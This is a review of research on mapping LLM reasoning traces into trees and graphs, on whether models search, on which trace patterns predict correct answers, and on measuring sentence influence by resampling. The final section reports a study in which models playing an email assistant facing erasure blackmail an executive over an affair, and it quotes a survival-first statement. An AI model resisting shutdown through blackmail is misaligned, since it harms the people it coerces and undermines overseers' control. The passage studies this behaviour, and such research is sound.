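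About 10.8% of nodes take part in a merge, and the cycles depend on the repetition labels being right. One false repetition label can also join two unrelated groups of steps. To check the labels, Banfi and colleagues compared 95 of Llama's edges with the majority view of two people and a Claude model, and found 85% agreement. But the majority marked only two of those edges as repetitions, and Llama had found one of them. The check therefore supports the labels for the other relations but provides almost no evidence about the repetition labels, which produce the cycles.

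| | LCoT2Tree | ReJump | ReasoningFlow | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A node is | A thought, placed by sketch step | A partial solution | A sentence or clause | One or more steps with the same content |
| Several parents | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Going back to an old result | Starts a new branch | Is a jump to the old node | Adds a node linked to the old one | Merges with the old node |
| Order of writing | Kept | Kept | Kept | Partly lost in merging |
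| Doubts and remarks | Absorbed into thoughts | Left out | Have their own nodes | Have their own nodes |

### Similar graphs from different models

Lee and colleagues used their graphs to compare models. They counted triplets, each consisting of two node types and the edge between them, such as a result that leads to a plan to verify it. They then measured how much the mix of triplets differs between two models, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

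$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, and it is zero when they match. It was 0.083 between two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.010 between the reasoning models from the same developers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. All four models answered the same questions, so the questions alone can't explain why the reasoning models' distributions are so much closer to each other.

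That does not explain the likeness. Training on right answers may push different models towards the same habits, or the models may have learned from overlapping text. Lee and colleagues say only that the training data may not overlap. Triplets also capture only local structure, so two traces could have the same mix of triplets but very different overall shapes.

Zeng and colleagues compared the trees (overall shape) and jumps (moves) in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's traces with those in R1's, before and after the model was trained on R1's traces. On MATH-500, tree similarity hardly changed, from 0.715 to 0.728, while jump similarity rose from 0.771 to 0.878. Training seems to have transferred R1's pattern of calculating, checking and backtracking much more than its way of breaking up a problem. On the Game of 24, both similarities rose, from 0.360 to 0.426 for trees and from 0.873 to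 0.905 for jumps.

### What would count as search

The branches alone in these maps are weak evidence that reasoning is search, in the sense that a chess program searches for a move, because a tool like LCoT2Tree produces a tree from any trace. A stricter test is whether the trace has the parts that a search algorithm needs.

| Part | In the Game of 24 | Where the maps record it |
|---|---|---|
| States | The numbers still available | ReJump's nodes |
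| Moves | Combining two of them | ReJump's calculation jumps, ReasoningFlow's *infer* edges |
| Evaluation of states | Judging whether the remaining numbers can still make 24 | ReasoningFlow's reflections, in part |
| Return to earlier states | Undoing a combination | Backtracking labels, CoT2Graph's cycles |
| A rule for what to try next | Finishing one branch before opening another, for example | Nowhere directly |

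Some systems clearly have all five parts. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes Tree of Thoughts, in which a language model proposes and rates partial solutions while an ordinary program selects which one to extend. The program can search breadth-first, keeping a fixed number of the best candidates at each depth, or depth-first, following one path until the rating falls below a threshold. A reasoning trace has no such program directing it, so any rule for choosing what to extend has to come from the model and be visible in the order of its attempts.

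Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, set a higher standard, which they call systematic exploration. They define a problem as a set of states, the permitted moves between them, a starting state and one or more goals. A systematic trace makes only permitted moves, reaches a goal, and contains only states needed to reach a goal or a dead end. A search that runs out of time before reaching a goal fails this definition, as does one that visits a state twice, so a trace that isn't systematic may still be a wasteful search.

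They also show why patchy search is easy to miss. Suppose a problem takes $d$ yes-or-no decisions, $m$ of the possible endings are correct, and the model keeps any needed branch with probability $q$. Their estimate of its chance of success is:

$$p = 1 - \left(1 - q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

With $q = 0.9$ and ten correct endings, the model almost always succeeds at a depth of 5. Its chance of success falls to about 77% at a depth of 20 and 15% at a depth of 40. The formula treats the correct endings as independent, although in a real tree they share branches. Even so, a model can do very well on shallow problems while regularly skipping parts of the tree.

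### Returning and trying alternatives

Models do return to earlier points and try something else. In their 1,260 automatically labelled traces, Lee and colleagues found 2,514 patterns that they associate with depth-first search and 161 proofs by contradiction. In the depth-first pattern, one assumption leads to another, as when a model works through the case where a number is even and then the case where it is odd. In a proof by contradiction, a later step refutes an assumption the model made in order to test it.

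That comes to about two depth-first patterns per trace and one proof by contradiction for every eight traces. The term "depth-first" is loose here, since two assumptions in a row are enough to count. The pattern doesn't show that the model covered every case, or that it opened cases within cases as a deep search would. Splitting a problem into cases is also standard in written mathematics, so a model could have learned it as a way of presenting a proof.

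Zeng and colleagues measure exploration more directly. They count the different solutions a model tries and measure the jump distance, the average number of edges between one attempted solution and the next. The distance is short when the model makes small variations on one idea and long when it starts afresh. All five reasoning models they tested tried many more solutions on the Game of 24 than on MATH-500 and jumped further between them. A model that is searching should behave this way, because most MATH-500 problems have only one or two workable routes.

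Training strengthened this difference. When Zeng and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on the Game of 24 with reinforcement learning, its jump distance grew, while a larger one trained on mathematics problems made shorter jumps. On the Game of 24, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B beat the ordinary models they came from mainly by trying more solutions, since a similar share of attempts succeeded in both groups. This is some of the best evidence that the branching helps models solve problems.

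The same maps also show that the models kept poor track of their attempts, since all five sometimes returned to a solution they had already tried. Lu and colleagues give two examples from one puzzle with the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it found a correct answer. QwQ-32B alternated between two failed ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

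A search program avoids this by keeping a list of the states it has visited. A model has its earlier attempts in the text, but it has to notice them. Lu and colleagues also asked six models from 2025 to list every distinct ordering of a set with repeated items, a task with a known complete answer. All six, including OpenAI's o3, missed a larger share of the orderings as their number increased, and this share grew faster for the smaller models. The experiments required models to write their reasoning in a fixed format, which may have made them search less well than they would have in their own words.

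### Whether looking ahead affects the choice

A model could write out a tree of possibilities and then choose on some other basis. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested this with four-in-a-row, a board game played on a 4-by-9 grid. They held a tournament among 27 models and analysed 9,696 traces from the 14 whose full reasoning they could read. They used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a tree of the moves the playing model had named, with the opponent's expected replies below them.

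The trees were shallow. The longest line in a trace ran an average of 1.8 moves ahead, and the deepest-searching model averaged 3.5. Earlier research estimated that people look four to six moves ahead in the same game. Researchers inferred that estimate by fitting a model to people's choices, so the human and model figures aren't strictly comparable.

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from the tree. They scored any position $s$ with a formula $h(s)$ that counts features such as unblocked lines of two or three pieces. In one version, they passed the scores up the whole tree by the standard minimax rule, which assumes that each side picks its best option:

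$$V(s) = \begin{cases} h(s) & \text{if the tree ends at } s \\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the model is to move} \\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the opponent is to move} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ stands for the positions that follow $s$ in the tree. The other version, called myopic, ignores everything after the model's own next move. The myopic version predicted every model's choices better than the full-tree version did. On the turns where only one version was right, the myopic version was right 1,236 times and the full-tree version 512 times. Earlier work on people had found the opposite.

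So the models wrote down replies and counter-replies but chose as if they had looked only one move ahead. However, the test scores deep positions with the formula rather than with the model's own written assessments. If the formula matches those assessments poorly, the full tree would predict badly for that reason. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because, when Chen and colleagues removed selected paragraphs from the traces, the choice of move again depended mostly on the shallow part of the tree.

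The search still helped the models play. Models that considered more first moves won more often, while looking further ahead made no measurable difference after accounting for the number of first moves. GPT-OSS-120B produced larger trees and won more games at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, although the longer reasoning could also have helped in other ways. The models' search resembles comparing a list of options more than planning several moves ahead.

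### Deciding what to try next

The hardest part to find in a trace is a rule for choosing the next attempt. Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, looked for one in Go problems where a group of stones lives or dies depending on the right first move. The full solution tree for each problem is known, so they could check how much of a model's effort went into the correct branch. They combine three quantities into one score:

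$$\text{SearchE} = 100 \times \left(0.5\,(1 - \mathrm{SWR}) + 0.3\,\mathrm{SFH} + 0.2\,(1 - \mathrm{SCR})\right)$$

SWR measures effort wasted on wrong first moves, SFH is higher when the correct move comes up immediately, and SCR is higher the later it comes up. For comparison, the team ran two Go programs, one that searches without guidance and another, KataGo, that has a neural network to suggest promising moves.

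Most of the language models scored much closer to the unguided program than to KataGo. They also had trouble proposing candidate moves. Kimi-K2.5 solved 52.0% of the easy problems when it could choose from four moves but 27.8% when it had to find the move itself, and its search score fell from 39.9 to 26.4. But half of the search score depends on thinking of the right move early, which a strong Go player can do at a glance. A low score may therefore reflect weak knowledge of Go as much as weak search. For closed models, the team had only summaries of the reasoning.

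Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, took the opposite approach and taught models a known rule. They used Sudoku and four-number Countdown, which has 1,152 possible search paths per game. A depth-first program solved the puzzles, and small models learned from a written record of every state it visited, including dead ends. Other models learned only from the correct solutions.

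On new Countdown games, the models trained on full records searched as they had been taught. They solved mostly the same games as the depth-first program and tended to make many mistakes on the same games it did. A language model can therefore carry out a search in text. But the models also learned the program's inefficiencies. With equal computing power, the models trained only on solutions did better at Countdown by making many separate attempts, although the search-trained models did better at Sudoku.

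Later reinforcement learning helped the search-trained models find better strategies than the one they had copied. The models were tiny (17 million parameters for Countdown) and learned only the puzzle, so the result shows what is possible but doesn't establish what DeepSeek-R1 does. *ChainSearch* (2026) extends this kind of training data to Countdown with six numbers, which by one estimate has over 5,400 times as many states as the four-number Game of 24. Its traces come from a modified version of A\*, a standard algorithm that uses estimates to decide which state to explore next, and they mark each return explicitly.

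### Search or the look of it

The case for calling reasoning a kind of search rests on what the branching achieves. Models try more alternatives on puzzles that need them, and training on such puzzles increases the variety of alternatives they try. Trying more options is also associated with better results in both the Game of 24 and four-in-a-row. There would be little reason to expect these patterns if the branches were only a style of writing.

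The case against calling this search is that the parts of a trace don't work together as they do in a search algorithm. The models lose track of what they have tried, skip parts of the tree when it gets large, and write out lines of play that barely affect their choice. A model can learn phrases like "Alternatively, maybe" and "that doesn't work" from texts in which someone searches, without learning to keep the records that make a search thorough.

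On this evidence, the models of 2025 and early 2026 search in a loose sense, at least on puzzles. They propose candidates, test them and move on when a candidate fails. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that they follow a consistent rule or cover the possibilities systematically. The question is more open for ordinary mathematics, because nobody has a full list of the states a solver could visit.

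A model may also do some of its search without writing it down. Qin and colleagues trained a version of their Countdown model on records that left out the last step of each search path, and it did about as well as the models that had learned only from solutions. It had apparently learned to look one step ahead without writing that step. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compares reasoning trees from recent frontier models on mathematics problems and finds that Astra's are much narrower than the others', with far fewer nodes but a similar depth. Astra may need fewer attempts, or it may make some of them without writing them out, and we can't tell which from a map of its text.

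## Which patterns of steps go with correct answers?

Several teams have used labels and graphs, which describe the form of a trace, to compare traces that end in right answers with those that end in wrong ones.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

In these studies, researchers collect traces whose answers they can grade, and describe each trace by features such as its length, the share of text spent checking or the shape of its graph. They then fit a statistical model that predicts from these features whether the answer is right, and test it on new traces.

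Jiang and colleagues collected 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong responses for each test, so guessing would score 50%. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1, length alone predicted correctness 74.1% of the time on MATH and 60.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Predictions from their trees were correct 80.8% and 72.4% of the time. On programming problems, the trees improved on length alone by less than one percentage point.

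The right and wrong responses weren't matched by question, which is a problem because hard questions produce both long traces and wrong answers. Suppose a model writes about 2,000 words on an easy question and gets it right 90% of the time, and writes about 8,000 words on a hard one and gets it right 30% of the time. Even if length made no difference within either question, calling every short trace right and every long trace wrong would be correct 80% of the time.

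Other features have the same problem. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) finds that models propose hypotheses more often as mathematics problems get harder, so wrong traces could contain more hypotheses simply because they tend to come from harder problems.

The remedy is to compare several traces for the same question. For trace $i$ on question $q$, let $m_{qi}$ be the feature and let $y_{qi}$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researcher subtracts each question's averages and correlates what remains:

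$$\tilde m_{qi} = m_{qi} - \bar m_q, \qquad \tilde y_{qi} = y_{qi} - \bar y_q$$

Questions that the model always or never solves drop out, because they can't show what separates a right attempt from a wrong one.

### Shorter traces, less reviewing, fewer dead ends

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) applied this method to ten reasoning models. They used 300 American competition problems from HARP and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, with 16 traces per question. A judge model labelled each chunk of text as progress or review, where review means reading, checking, restating or revisiting existing material without advancing the reasoning.

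For most of the models, shorter traces and traces with a smaller share of review were more often correct than other traces for the same question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern for review on mathematics. The correlations were most consistent on the harder competition problems. For every model except Claude, the 16 traces for each question came from four temperature settings, and temperature could affect both length and accuracy.

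*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also compares traces of different lengths for the same question. On questions that a model solves only some of the time, accuracy peaks near or slightly below the average length of the correct traces and falls for shorter and longer traces, so the shortest trace isn't necessarily the best one. On easy questions and on the hardest ones, length makes little difference.

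Feng and colleagues suspected that length and review were both side effects of failed attempts. A model that follows a dead end writes extra text, then writes more while backing out of it. They had Claude 3.7 draw each trace as a graph and colour the steps in abandoned branches, which gave them a measure called the failed-step fraction:

$$\mathrm{FSF} = \frac{\text{steps in failed branches}}{\text{all steps}}$$

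A step counts as failed if the model gave up on the branch it belongs to, so a trace that goes straight to a wrong answer can have a failed-step fraction of zero. A lower fraction still went with higher accuracy for all ten models on both tests, including Claude 3.7 on mathematics, and no other measure was as consistent.

So failed branches could well explain the other two results, but each regression includes only one of the three measures. A regression with all three would test directly whether length and review are still associated with correct answers among traces with the same fraction of failed steps.

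### Two tests of cause

In the first test, Feng and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question and picked the one whose trace had the lowest failed-step fraction. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random pick. They describe the result as causal evidence, which seems wrong. Picking a trace doesn't change its steps, so the gain shows only that the failed-step fraction predicts which answers to a question are correct, not that lowering it would improve the answers.

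On a further set of HARP problems, however, picking the Qwen trace with the least text or the least review reduced accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that these problems were in Qwen's training data.

The second test does intervene on the traces. It used 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, each cut off just after a failed branch. The model then continued eight times from each of three versions: one with the branch left in, one with it deleted, and one with a short summary in its place. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

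| Model | Branch | Left in | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | First | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the branch helped in all four cases, so the text of an abandoned attempt can keep affecting a model after it moves on. For R1, replacing the branch with a summary kept most of the gain, which suggests that the length or detail of the failed text does more harm than the information that the idea failed. GPT-OSS's first branch doesn't fit that explanation, since the summary there was barely better than the full branch.

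The experiment supports a narrower causal claim than "failed branches lower accuracy". Every edited trace had ended in a wrong answer, so its text probably contained whatever caused the error. Deleting a different passage of the same length might also have helped, but the experiment didn't test this. It also left out traces that ended in correct answers, where a failed branch may have helped by ruling something out.

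### What follows exploration

The failed-step fraction treats all dead ends alike. Li and colleagues looked instead at what a model does immediately after floating an idea. They took 500 of the labelled ThinkARM traces, from five open reasoning models, and fitted a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ holds more than 70 features of a trace, including its length, the share of tokens under each label and the number of times each label follows each of the others. A penalty on large weights pushes many weights to zero. Because the features are standardised, a rise of one standard deviation in a feature with weight $w$ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^w$, with the other features held fixed.

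| Feature | Weight | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Explore followed by Monitor | +0.41 | 1.51 |
| Explore followed by Analyze | +0.31 | 1.36 |
| Share of Verify | +0.21 | 1.23 |
| Total length | −0.36 | 0.70 |
| Explore followed by Answer | −0.41 | 0.66 |
| Explore followed by Verify | −0.45 | 0.64 |
| Share of Explore | −0.54 | 0.58 |

Li and colleagues conclude that successful and unsuccessful traces diverge after the model explores a tentative idea. In successful traces, the model tends to pause or begin a fresh analysis. In unsuccessful ones, it checks the idea before developing it or goes straight to an answer.

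This is plausible, and a measure of length would miss it. But the regression doesn't control for the question, so the large negative weight on exploring may largely reflect hard problems. The features also overlap. A trace that explores more will usually contain more of every transition out of Explore, and a regression can give opposite weights to two features that mostly rise together. With 500 traces and no margins of error on the weights, the exact ranking isn't very reliable.

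### Does checking go with right answers or wrong ones?

The positive weight on Verify appears to contradict the finding that traces with less review do better. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) supports the positive weight, finding that models' incorrect traces contain relatively less checking. By contrast, people in the same data devote more of their reasoning to monitoring and controlling their own thinking when they end up wrong (25%) than when they end up right (17%).

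Much of the conflict probably comes from differing definitions. Feng and colleagues labelled 30 traces from R1 and Qwen3-235B by hand and counted 64% of the text as review. In ThinkARM, only about 10% of R1's tokens are labelled Verify. Review therefore includes much that would get other labels in ThinkARM, such as rereading the question, repeating a result or going back to try something else.

Problem difficulty could explain some of the rest. On an easy problem, a model can reach the answer quickly and spend much of the remaining text checking it, as Qwen3 did on grade-school questions. Across questions, a high share of Verify may therefore indicate an easy problem, which would produce a positive weight even if the checks did not help. Comparing traces for the same question removes that effect.

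The weight also applies only when everything else stays fixed, including the transitions. Explore followed by Verify has a strongly negative weight, and so do Verify followed by Read and Verify followed by Plan (−0.25 each). More checking in a real trace would change several of these features at once, so the total effect could be positive or negative. Applying the ThinkARM labels to many traces per question would be the obvious way to find out.

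### What a graph adds

Banfi and colleagues asked in 2026 whether the full graph of a trace predicts correctness better than a tree does. Their predictor uses the positions of the steps and the links between them, but not the text. The table shows its accuracy on GPQA.

| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
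| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The graph came first each time, but the gains are modest. Each test set for the 7B model had 100 traces, so the lead over trees is about two traces per set. Across 11 random splits of the data, the graph's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as large as the lead. A simpler network that averages the features of the steps and links, without passing information along the graph, scored 68.4%. Because the traces aren't matched by question, all these predictors may partly be picking up how difficult the question is.

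A second experiment avoids that problem. Banfi and colleagues sampled five answers to each MMLU-Pro question from the 7B model and had the predictor choose one. Accuracy rose from 43.2% for an average answer to 54.5%. A perfect chooser would have scored 68.3%, and the best method that didn't use graphs scored 2.9 points lower than the predictor. This is better evidence for the graphs than the GPQA scores, because the predictor had to distinguish between attempts at the same question.

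To see what the predictor relied on, the researchers searched for the smallest set of steps that would preserve each prediction. When the predictor correctly identified a right answer, these steps were concentrated in the first 20–25% of the trace, where the model mostly sets up the problem and plans. For wrong answers, they were concentrated in the middle and tended to draw on many earlier steps.

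Nearly every trace starts by setting up the problem, so this finding means that the position and links of early steps help to identify correct traces. It doesn't show that good planning produces right answers, because the method explains the predictor, which has no information about the quality of a plan. Banfi and colleagues say that the pattern for wrong answers doesn't establish a cause.

The patterns may not carry over well between models either. A predictor trained on MiMo's traces worked almost as well on the distilled 7B model's traces as one trained on those traces, but a predictor trained on the distilled model's traces did much worse on MiMo's. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compares 97 pairs of right and wrong traces that Llama3-8B wrote for the same logic problems, and finds no single surface pattern that separates the right traces from the wrong ones.

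### What happens to false steps

The graphs contain almost no information about whether an individual step is true. Banfi and colleagues trained a related predictor to sort steps into correct, partly false and false, and it identified only 7.0% of the partly false steps and 7.9% of the false ones. Random guessing among the three labels would identify a third of them. Redundant steps were much easier to detect, at 66.5%, because redundancy depends on how a step relates to others, whereas a step with a wrong number can have the same connections as a correct one.

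Finding every false step wouldn't identify every wrong answer. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that every stated equation is true in 67.1% of the failed solutions to mathematics problems it examines. In one, the model multiplies 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem doesn't call for, and calculates correctly from there.

Traces also often contain false steps that the final answer doesn't depend on. Lee and colleagues had a judge model mark the errors in traces from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, then followed the links in the ReasoningFlow graphs from each error towards the final answer. On average, 79.6% of the errors never connected to the final answer, 6.0% connected to a correct one, and 14.4% connected to a wrong one.

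Those figures are averages over six combinations of model and test, in which the unconnected share ranged from 63.9% (GPT-OSS on AIME) to 89.3% (R1 on AIME). Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 82.8% unconnected and 11.2% carried through. These are shares of errors, not traces, and a single error can make an answer wrong, so a low share doesn't mean that errors rarely cause wrong answers.

When people reviewed 153 of the steps the judge had flagged, 61% were clearly errors, 19% were partly errors and 20% weren't errors at all. A missing link can also make an error look unused, but when Lee and colleagues checked 30 unconnected errors by hand, they attributed only 10% to a missing link. Most of the others belonged to approaches the model had dropped or to steps it had corrected. Relabelling R1's AIME traces with GPT-5.1 left the unconnected share almost unchanged, at 89.7%, but lowered the share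 carried through from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors are unconnected therefore looks solid, but the split among the remaining errors depends on which model labels the links.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reaches a similar result without graphs. Of 24 traces that contained an error but ended correctly, only two lacked a sound argument for the answer. In one, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but amplitude is the wrong quantity. The answer was still correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency too.

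An error can make a correct answer less likely even if no later step builds on it. The graphs show which earlier steps a step appears to depend on, but the model generates each step with all the earlier text as input. In the deletion experiment on R1 and GPT-OSS, the branches that lowered the chance of a correct answer were ones the model had already abandoned.

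## Which sentences change the final answer?

The deletion experiment on R1 and GPT-OSS removed whole branches, so it can't show which sentences in them mattered. To measure the influence of a single sentence, researchers compare the model's answers with and without that sentence in the trace. They can take the sentence out in several ways, and the choice affects which kinds of sentence seem to matter most.

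### Forcing an early answer

The oldest method is to stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer immediately. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried this on a 175-billion-parameter chat model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace after every sentence, asked for an answer at each cut, and checked whether that answer matched the one the model gave after the full trace.

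On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Without any reasoning, the model already scored between 82% and 96% on the science questions, compared with 28% on AQuA, so the reasoning had much less to change on the science questions. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, accuracy rose by only one percentage point, even though reasoning affected the answers more than on any other set except AQuA.

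Those traces averaged four sentences, but researchers now apply the same method to much longer ones. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model, and recorded the model's confidence each time. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They excluded traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where the reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5, and big jumps are probably less common in those traces.

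Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, combine forced answers with small changes to the numbers in a trace. Their score for a step $s$ is the average of two effects:

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change in the probability of the original answer when the numbers in the step are altered. The first is measured with the earlier steps unchanged, which tests whether the answer needs this step. The second is measured with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too, which tests whether the step can lead to the answer without their support.

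Few steps score high. In the traces that a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 wrote on AIME problems, 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. About a third of the steps that the 1.1-trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 wrote on MATH scored 0.005 or less. Most of the low-scoring steps across the models were intermediate calculations, but calculation is usually the most common kind of step, so this doesn't show that calculations matter less. The method also works better on calculations than on plans, which often contain no numbers to alter.

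A more basic problem is that forced answers measure what a model can work out from the text so far. This means the method credits the sentence that supplies the last piece of information, even if an earlier sentence led the model to it. In sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, the model proposes converting the number to decimal. When Bogdan and colleagues forced an answer at that point, accuracy was zero because the model hadn't done the conversion yet, so this method would credit a later calculation.

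### Letting the model finish

Resampling avoids this problem because the model can carry out a plan before it answers. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 rollouts from just before each sentence and 100 from just after it. They call the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers the sentence's resampling importance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 rollouts are right without the sentence and 90 of 100 are right with it. If all the wrong rollouts give the same wrong answer, the divergence is:

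$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} \approx 0.75$$

However, "without the sentence" here only means that the model writes its own next sentence, which may mean the same thing as the original. Suppose the model paraphrases the original in 20 of the 100 rollouts, and 18 of those 20 are right. The other 80 rollouts then contain 22 right answers, or 27.5%. If we drop the paraphrases and compare 27.5% with 90%, the divergence rises to 1.11.

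Counterfactual importance drops them in this way:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

$S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ is the one the model writes in its place. $A_{S_i}$ stands for the final answers with the original kept, $A'_{S_i}$ for those with it replaced, and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". To compare meanings, Bogdan and colleagues use a small language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They treat two sentences as different if their lists have a cosine similarity, a measure of how closely they match, below 0.8.

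They chose a cutoff of 0.8 because it was the median score for all pairs of original and replacement sentences, so about half of the replacements count as different by definition. A stricter or looser cutoff could change the results.

The two alternatives to sentence 13 that led to the right answer largely reworded the same plan, which shows why the filter helps. Across all rollouts, accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13.

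Bogdan and colleagues suggest in an appendix that plain resampling may overestimate the importance of sentences that the model tends to repeat. In the invented example, it may instead underestimate their importance. If a paraphrase has the same effect as the original, including it makes the two sets of answers more alike and lowers the score.

### Plans and doubts compared with calculations

Bogdan and colleagues applied both methods to 20 traces from the distilled R1 on ten problems. Calculations changed the answer most under forced answers, but planning and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance than calculation and recalling facts. Self-checks and statements of the final answer had low counterfactual importance. They call the most influential sentences thought anchors and say they are typically plans or backtracking. The result isn't specific to backtracking, because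 their uncertainty management category is broader.

The difference is likely because several plans are possible, but the arithmetic that follows a plan is mostly fixed. When the researchers resampled a planning sentence, the new sentence often had a different meaning, whereas a resampled calculation was usually much the same as the original.

This leaves fewer usable rollouts for calculations, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ from the original. But this noise probably doesn't explain why plans score higher. KL divergence can't be negative, so random noise tends to raise it, and the noise should be worst for calculations.

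Repeating the experiment with R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced the same ranking. The repeat used the same ten problems, so it supports the result for a second model but not for other kinds of problem.

Resampling can also measure how one sentence affects a later one. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a sentence like the later one appears in runs that keep the earlier sentence and in runs where the model replaces it with something different. In one trace, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number a 488-page book. It misses one of the 4s and gets 89 instead of 90.

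The next sentence, that this seems a large difference, made each of five later sentences of doubt or checking 25 to 32 percentage points more likely, although the trace still ended in a wrong answer. An earlier sentence that added up the 4s made one of those five, a recheck of the hundreds place, 22 points less likely. A sentence can therefore affect much of the later text without leading the model to the right answer.

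### When a removed idea comes back

Counterfactual importance only requires the replacement sentence to be different. The model can still write the removed idea later, which makes the original sentence look unimportant even if the idea was essential. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore remove the idea repeatedly. After resampling, they find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the original. If it is close enough, they resample again from that point, until the idea is gone. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience.

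They then calculate a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, using only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Macar and colleagues tested it on a scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that the company will erase it at 5 pm and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. For each of four open-weight models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. A judge model sorted the responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

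Sentences about survival, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them barely changed what the models did, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, while plans had more influence. The ordinary counterfactual measure had given all the categories similar scores, so this difference appeared only after the researchers stopped the ideas from returning.

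I find the result for survival statements more convincing than the result for plans. If the researchers remove a plan to threaten Kyle and keep only the rollouts where no such plan reappears, the model has probably decided to do something else in most of them. Those rollouts will contain little blackmail whether or not the removed sentence had any influence, which can inflate the score for plans. Survival statements are less affected because a model can plan blackmail without making one. The labelling instructions also put plans that emphasise survival in the self-preservation category, which should have raised that category's score.

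The result concerns what the models wrote about survival, which may differ from what drove their behaviour. The shutdown emails stayed in the prompt in every rollout, so a model could respond to the threat without mentioning its own survival. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't rule out self-preservation as a motive.

### Why handwritten edits can mislead

Many earlier experiments changed a trace by inserting text the model hadn't written. Lanham and colleagues, for instance, had another model put a mistake into one sentence and then let the original model continue. If the inserted text doesn't fit the rest of the trace, the model may ignore or correct it, in which case the experiment will understate how much the model's own sentences matter.

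Macar and colleagues tested this by adding sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from a different trace by the same model. They also resampled the model at the same point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning. Sentences from the first three sources had almost no effect on the blackmail rate, while the resampled sentences had much larger effects and sometimes stopped the blackmail entirely.

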